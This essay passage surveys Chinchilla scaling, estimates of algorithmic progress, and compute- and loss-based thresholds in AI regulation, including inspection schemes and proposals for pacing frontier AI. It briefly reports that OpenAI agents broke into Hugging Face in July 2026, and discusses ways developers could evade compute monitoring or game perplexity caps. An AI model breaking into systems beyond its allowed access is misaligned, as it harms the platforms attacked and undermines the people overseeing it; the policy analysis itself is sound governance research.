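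Nesov cut the compute estimate to a quarter of its earlier value, which at the old ratio of 120 tokens per parameter would halve the model to about 325 billion active parameters. Given Anthropic's prices, he thought a model that small would mean the company was using its chips implausibly inefficiently. So he also lowered the assumed ratio to 60, which raises the size by a factor of 1.4, to about 450 billion.

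The result is a guess because it depends on a compute figure that Anthropic has not given for any particular Opus model, and on the assumption that training was compute-optimal. Nesov thinks that both OpenAI and Anthropic train some models on more tokens than is compute-optimal. At 200 tokens per parameter, the same compute would give only 250 billion active parameters. But if 450 billion is right and an eighth of the parameters are active, as Nesov assumed, the whole model has about 3.6 trillion parameters, roughly twice the figure reported for GPT-4. The 2024 decline in model size would then have been temporary.

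### How much of AI progress was Chinchilla?

Researchers measure an improvement in training methods by its compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which it cuts the compute needed to reach the same performance. A gain of 2 means a developer can match the old result with half the compute.

In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated the total gain from improvements in pretraining. Using results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, they fitted a version of the loss formula in which each parameter and token becomes more effective every year. The compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. Extrapolating from 2014 to 2023 gives a gain of about 22,000 times. They called this extrapolation naive because no pair of models in their data shows a gain that large.

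Gundlach and colleagues tried to attribute the total efficiency gain between 2012 and 2023 to particular inventions. They removed modern components from a small model one at a time and found that all of them together reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of ten. The gains they found at larger scales came mainly from replacing the LSTM, an older type of network, with the transformer, the design behind today's language models. They extrapolated their results to a typical 2023 budget of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP and estimated that the switch to transformers trained by Kaplan's rule gave a 352-fold gain, the move from Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's gave 3.7-fold, and everything else gave 2.6-fold. Multiplied together, these account for a gain of about 3,360-fold.

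Chinchilla accounts for about 16% of that total on a logarithmic scale. The total is uncertain because the experiments used models with fewer than 30 million parameters. Changing the difference between the LSTM and transformer exponents by 25% gives totals from 485 to about 36,000, even when the curves are anchored to measured results.

The Chinchilla figure also needs correcting, because Gundlach and colleagues used DeepMind's printed constants. With Epoch's coefficients, the gain at the same budget is a factor of about 2.4. That budget would train a model with 50 billion parameters on 43 billion tokens under Kaplan's formula, compared with about 10 billion parameters and 210 billion tokens under the corrected Chinchilla formula.

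The gain grows with scale because Kaplan's rule adds training text slowly. As budgets rise, the size penalty almost disappears but the data penalty barely falls, so most of the extra compute is wasted. The corrected formula gives a gain of about 17 at 10^25 FLOP, where Kaplan's rule would train a 6.4-trillion-parameter model on only 260 billion tokens.

Nobody trained such a model. Ho and colleagues estimated the gain at 1.75 for models the size of GPT-2 and 4 for models the size of PaLM. They argued that developers' practice was close to Kaplan's rule, since GPT-3 and PaLM were trained on fewer than two tokens per parameter. But at GPT-3's budget, Kaplan's own formula recommends about 0.2 tokens per parameter. By the corrected formula, a developer following Kaplan exactly would have used 5.5 times as much compute as necessary, while OpenAI used only 1.6 times as much. Gopher and PaLM used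 about 2.0 and 1.7 times as much. These calculations apply a formula derived from DeepMind's data to other companies' models, but they agree with Nardo's finding that growth in 45 real models fell between the two rules. The historical gain was therefore probably closer to 2 than to 4.

The switch to Chinchilla scaling was also a gain that developers could make only once. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an online essay, describes it as the correction of a single mistake, and forecasters cannot expect developers to find a similar mistake every year.

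*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Epoch and Google DeepMind, gives a newer estimate of the yearly rate of progress in methods. It uses scores from 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on one scale of capability. The researchers measured how much capability rises with compute within families of models that share a training method, then attributed the remaining improvement at the frontier to better methods. Their central estimate is that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of six each year. At that pace, a one-off 2.4-fold gain in compute efficiency equals about six months of progress.

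The sixfold figure is very uncertain, with a range from 1 to 50, because it relies on just three families of Meta's Llama models. Llama 2 alone implies a factor of 4 a year and Llama 3.1 a factor of 20. Later that December, *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with AI risk, put the rate at a factor of 16 to 60 a year. Its estimate covers 2023 to 2025, includes improvements made after pretraining, and tracks the least compute that any developer had needed to reach each level of capability. A commenter on the LessWrong version objected that the result depends mostly on Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3, two models widely thought to have used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods. Later models could match these two with much less compute partly because the two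 had used so much.

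## 2023 to 2026: training compute as a basis for regulation

While forecasters used training compute to predict what models would be able to do, governments began using it to decide which models to regulate. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) made the fullest case for this. Large training runs are hard to hide because they need thousands of specialised chips and a lot of electricity. Governments can withhold chips from a developer, but they can hardly withhold data or algorithms, which are easy to copy. Chips are also easy to count, and only a few companies can make the most advanced ones.

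Heim and Koessler wrote in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) that a developer can estimate a training run's compute before the run begins, so a regulator can act before the model exists. Large runs are also expensive, so the rules apply mainly to companies that can afford to comply.

The Chinchilla result strengthened the case for basing regulation on training compute rather than parameter count. Training compute depends on both parameters (N) and training tokens (D), with C ≈ 6ND, so a developer cannot get under a compute threshold by trading one for the other. A threshold of 100 billion parameters would have covered GPT-3 and Gopher but missed the more capable Chinchilla.

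*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed a way for inspectors to verify compliance with such rules, even between rival countries. Software built into each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model's parameters. Developers would keep training records detailed enough for an inspector to check that a declared run produced those snapshots. A snapshot that matched no declared run would reveal a hidden run. Governments would also track chip sales so that nobody could build up a large unmonitored stock.

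Inspectors could check a random sample of chips instead of every chip. If a secret training run used 1% of a country's chips, a sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If the run used only 0.01%, inspectors would need to sample about 30,000 chips for the same chance. Verification therefore gets much harder as the compute needed for a dangerous model falls.

Nardo thought scarce text would make international coordination easier, because the few companies with enough of it could reach an agreement more readily than many could. Epoch's later estimate of the text supply weakens this argument, since the need for chips and money, rather than text, keeps new developers out at 10^26 FLOP.

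### The thresholds in law

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to tell the US government about training runs above 10^26 FLOP and to share the results of their safety tests. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Compute thresholds now have legal force mainly in the European Union and several American states.

| Rule | Threshold | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
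| US executive order | 10^26 FLOP, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Revoked |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Duties apply since August 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 FLOP | Takes effect in January 2027 |

At 20 tokens per parameter, the EU threshold corresponds to a model with about 290 billion parameters trained on 5.8 trillion tokens. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model above the threshold poses systemic risk, and the developer must then assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. A developer can challenge the presumption by arguing that its model is not dangerous enough, and the European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

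In 2024 California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, arguing that a focus on the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security. SB 53, which he signed a year later, still uses a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, and counts compute used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. Its strictest requirements apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, who must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. New York and Illinois have enacted similar laws, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with California's.

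A compute threshold determines only which models and developers a law covers. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that California said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. The reporting threshold is based on the type of incident and the harm it causes, so a lower compute threshold would not have changed California's conclusion.

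SB 53 also directs a state agency to recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether to change the law's definitions. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) lists the choice of which companies to cover among the decisions that will shape how California manages risk for years.

### What fits under a fixed threshold

A compute threshold is based on the assumption that a given amount of compute produces roughly a given level of ability. Chinchilla was an early demonstration of how much that level can change with the split between parameters and training data. For a model trained at exactly the EU threshold using Kaplan's formula for the split, Epoch's corrected coefficients give a loss of 1.973. This is almost the same as Chinchilla's loss, although Chinchilla used only about a seventeenth of the compute. With 20 tokens per parameter, a model trained at the threshold would have a loss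 of 1.912.

In practice, developers probably gained only about a factor of two from better allocation. Other improvements matter more for a threshold because they continue year after year. At the central estimate of sixfold progress a year, performance that took 10^26 FLOP in October 2023 would take about 5 × 10^23 three years later. That estimate is very uncertain, but even a much slower rate would leave a fixed threshold well out of date within a few years.

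Overtraining, by contrast, can bring a model up to the American threshold when an equally capable compute-optimal model would stay under it. A developer could use 10^26 FLOP to train a model with about 400 billion parameters on 41 trillion tokens, roughly 100 tokens per parameter. By the earlier calculation, a compute-optimal model would reach the same loss with 7.9 × 10^25 FLOP. The overtrained model takes half as much compute to run, so its developer can serve about twice as many users or run twice as many copies with the same chips. Regulating the overtrained model first makes some sense if the danger comes from wide use. But if the danger comes from ability alone, the threshold covers only one of two equally dangerous models, and it gives developers near it a reason to train the larger, compute-optimal one.

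Sara Hooker's *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) argued that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain, and changes too quickly, to support such thresholds. One of her examples was Falcon 180B, a 2023 model from the United Arab Emirates that much smaller models soon outperformed, including the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. Training Falcon took about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP by the 6ND formula, compared with 7.2 × 10^23 for the small Llama. Hooker recommended thresholds that change over time and an index that combines compute with other measures of risk.

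Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, raised another problem in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), which is that training thresholds leave out inference compute, the compute used to run a model. Reasoning models depend on it for much of their ability, because they work through a problem at length before answering and do better with more compute. Ord distinguished between using it to answer customers' questions and using it inside a company to train better models. When customers need a lot of inference compute for each answer, the cost limits how widely a dangerous ability can spread at first. Inside a company, using that much compute could speed up progress without outsiders noticing.

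The Chinese company DeepSeek was an early example of how much a developer can improve a model after pretraining. Training its V3 model, which has 37 billion active parameters, on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the EU threshold. DeepSeek then turned V3 into R1 using reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trying tasks and receiving rewards for good results. R1, released in January 2025, matched OpenAI's o1, then a leading reasoning model, on several mathematics and coding tests.

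Heim and Koessler accepted that compute is an imprecise measure of risk. They defended thresholds as a first filter, an easy way to pick out models that deserve a closer look, and wanted regulators to use other evidence, such as tests of what a model can do, before deciding which safeguards it needs. This is a good answer to the complaint that thresholds catch harmless models, since regulators can exempt those models after examining them. It is less convincing for dangerous models below the threshold, which nobody would then examine. The EU's power to designate smaller models helps only if the Commission already has some reason to suspect them.

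### How many models would the thresholds cover?

A fixed threshold that misses some capable models may also cover far more models than regulators planned for. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), Kumar and Manning gave 90% intervals for the number of models that would exceed the two main thresholds by the end of 2028: 103 to 306 for the EU's 10^25 FLOP and 45 to 148 for 10^26 FLOP. They expected each year to add more models than the one before.

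They also considered a threshold defined relative to the largest training run so far. A threshold covering every model within a factor of ten of that run would capture a median of 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028. A regulator could examine that many models closely. But a relative threshold needs a reliable figure for the largest run, and companies rarely publish one. The forecast also depends on the accuracy of outside estimates of how much compute developers use, and at the end of 2026 Anthropic said such estimates had usually been too high for its own models.

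### Anthropic's disclosure and international agreements

On 4 December 2026, Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 scaling study and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most Claude models released that year had used less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that set new performance records. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), he attributed this to rapid algorithmic progress and argued that training compute had become an inadequate guide to a model's capabilities. Sam McCandlish, who co-wrote the 2020 study, later clarified that the compute total includes reinforcement learning.

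On a literal reading of SB 53, a model trained with less than 10^26 FLOP is not a frontier model, however capable it is. Anthropic would still be a frontier developer if any of its models exceeded that threshold, but the duties for each new frontier model would not apply to most of its 2026 releases. The EU's lower threshold may well cover them, but nobody outside the company can be sure, because the disclosure gave no figures for individual models and said that many had used "considerably less".

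On LessWrong, backslashN called the disclosure bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring compute. One such proposal, Plan A, would publish algorithmic advances, because inspectors would be monitoring every cluster large enough to exploit them. If frontier models need less compute than the plan's designers assumed, smaller, unmonitored clusters could become dangerous sooner. Another commenter concluded that a pause under Plan A could not last as long, because covert projects would be easier than its designers expected.

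Vladimir Nesov replied that a claim about "most" models is consistent with the strongest ones having used more. He suggested that Claude Fable 5.0, one of Anthropic's top models, might have taken 3 × 10^26 FLOP. If methods found since then cut the requirement by a factor of three, as he guessed, matching it would still take 10^26 FLOP, and matching the newer Fable 5.2 would take more. He also expected Anthropic's next large model to use about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP. These are an outsider's guesses, but his main point doesn't depend on them. The relevant figure for verification is the compute needed for the first dangerous capability, and the average Claude model is a poor guide to that.

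An Nvidia H100, a standard AI chip since 2022, performs about 4 × 10^14 operations a second in training at 40% of its peak speed. A run of 10^26 FLOP therefore takes about 29,000 H100s for 100 days, and a cluster of that size is large and conspicuous. A run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 2,900 over the same period, and far more companies and universities have that many for ordinary purposes. A treaty could lower its threshold as methods improve, but each reduction would add legitimate clusters to the list that inspectors have to monitor.

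### Limiting loss instead of compute

Twelve days before Anthropic's disclosure, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed regulating models by their results. His *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) argued that developers should compare their models by perplexity, a measure derived from loss. A perplexity of ten is equivalent to the uncertainty of a choice among ten equally likely next tokens. Developers would agree on "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements", and would not cross a limit until they were better at understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

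A regulatory threshold based on loss avoids the main weakness that Chinchilla exposed in compute thresholds. A better split between parameters and data brings a model closer to the loss threshold, as do better algorithms and cleaner data. An overtrained model and a compute-optimal one with the same loss fall on the same side of the threshold.

Pachocki also published the loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, analysed the figures for 13 models in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026). On a fixed set of text from OpenAI's own codebase, loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. METR estimates that the rate increased by a factor of four to ten. Broader measures of capability did not accelerate as much.

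The cause of the acceleration is disputed. On LessWrong, gw (2026) argued in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed its problems and applied two years of accumulated research with plenty of spare compute. If so, much of the drop would be a one-time recovery, like the switch to Chinchilla scaling, and extrapolating it would be a mistake. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Toby Ord suspected that the shape of the curve was an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubted this but noted that OpenAI had admitted the test set was small.

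The same data also contain the best evidence against relying on loss alone. Mowshowitz pointed out that GPT-5.2, released almost three years after GPT-4, was barely better by this measure. Most of OpenAI's progress in that period came from work done after pretraining. A limit set in 2023 just below GPT-4's loss would have permitted nearly all of that progress.

One of Kaplan's three objections to using loss as a limit was that pretraining loss doesn't reflect the effects of reinforcement learning, which can be large. Lorica (2026) noted in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on Anthropic's capability index, which combines scores from many tests. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet, 3.5 to 3.7, had almost identical losses and scored 130, 133 and 140. A cap on pretraining would push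 developers towards more reinforcement learning, which has alignment risks of its own. SB 53's compute count is better than loss on this point because it includes reinforcement learning.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, supported the proposal with reservations. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) considered a simple version in which, for at least a few months, companies stop training models with lower perplexity. They thought a company could cheat, for example by training a model never to produce the letter Z. The model would have infinite perplexity on ordinary text but could still be extremely capable. Auditors would notice this, but a company might cheat more subtly by dividing text into tokens in an unusual way or using a training objective other than predicting the next token.

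Larsen and colleagues worried more that, under a cap, companies would keep finding better algorithms without using them. Rivals might steal those algorithms, and companies could use them to advance suddenly if the cap ended. They also thought that reinforcement learning on existing pretrained models might be enough to produce a superhuman AI researcher. They still favoured the proposal as it stood, provided a reasonable third party enforced it, because it would provide more time and give companies a standard to improve on. They would support it more strongly if it also restricted algorithmic research.

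Setting the number would be difficult too. By the corrected Chinchilla formula, a compute-optimal model trained with 10^26 FLOP has a loss only 0.063 above the formula's floor, E. At that scale, an error of 0.01 in measuring loss is equivalent to a factor of about 2.6 in compute. The floor is also uncertain, as Pachocki acknowledged, and Epoch's correction moved DeepMind's estimate of it by 0.12. Regulators also can't use one company's figure for another. OpenAI's losses and the formula's come from different text and probably different tokens, which is why OpenAI's recent pace of 0.156 a year would appear to cover the whole 0.063 in about five months.

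Anthropic instead proposes basing limits on several tests of finished models. The tests would cover what the models can do, whether they can evade monitoring, and how much of the work of developing new AI they already do. Independent evaluators inside the companies would check the results. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, by Dean and Larsen (2026), returns to compute but measures how companies divide all of it, including how much they use for research and for serving customers. Each company would log every job that runs on its chips. In Dean and Larsen's example, research to improve capabilities takes 66% of a company's compute without a slowdown and 20% with one. They thought their basic logging method was too easy to cheat, but estimated that stronger audits could keep the error to about 6% even if companies tried to hide their work.
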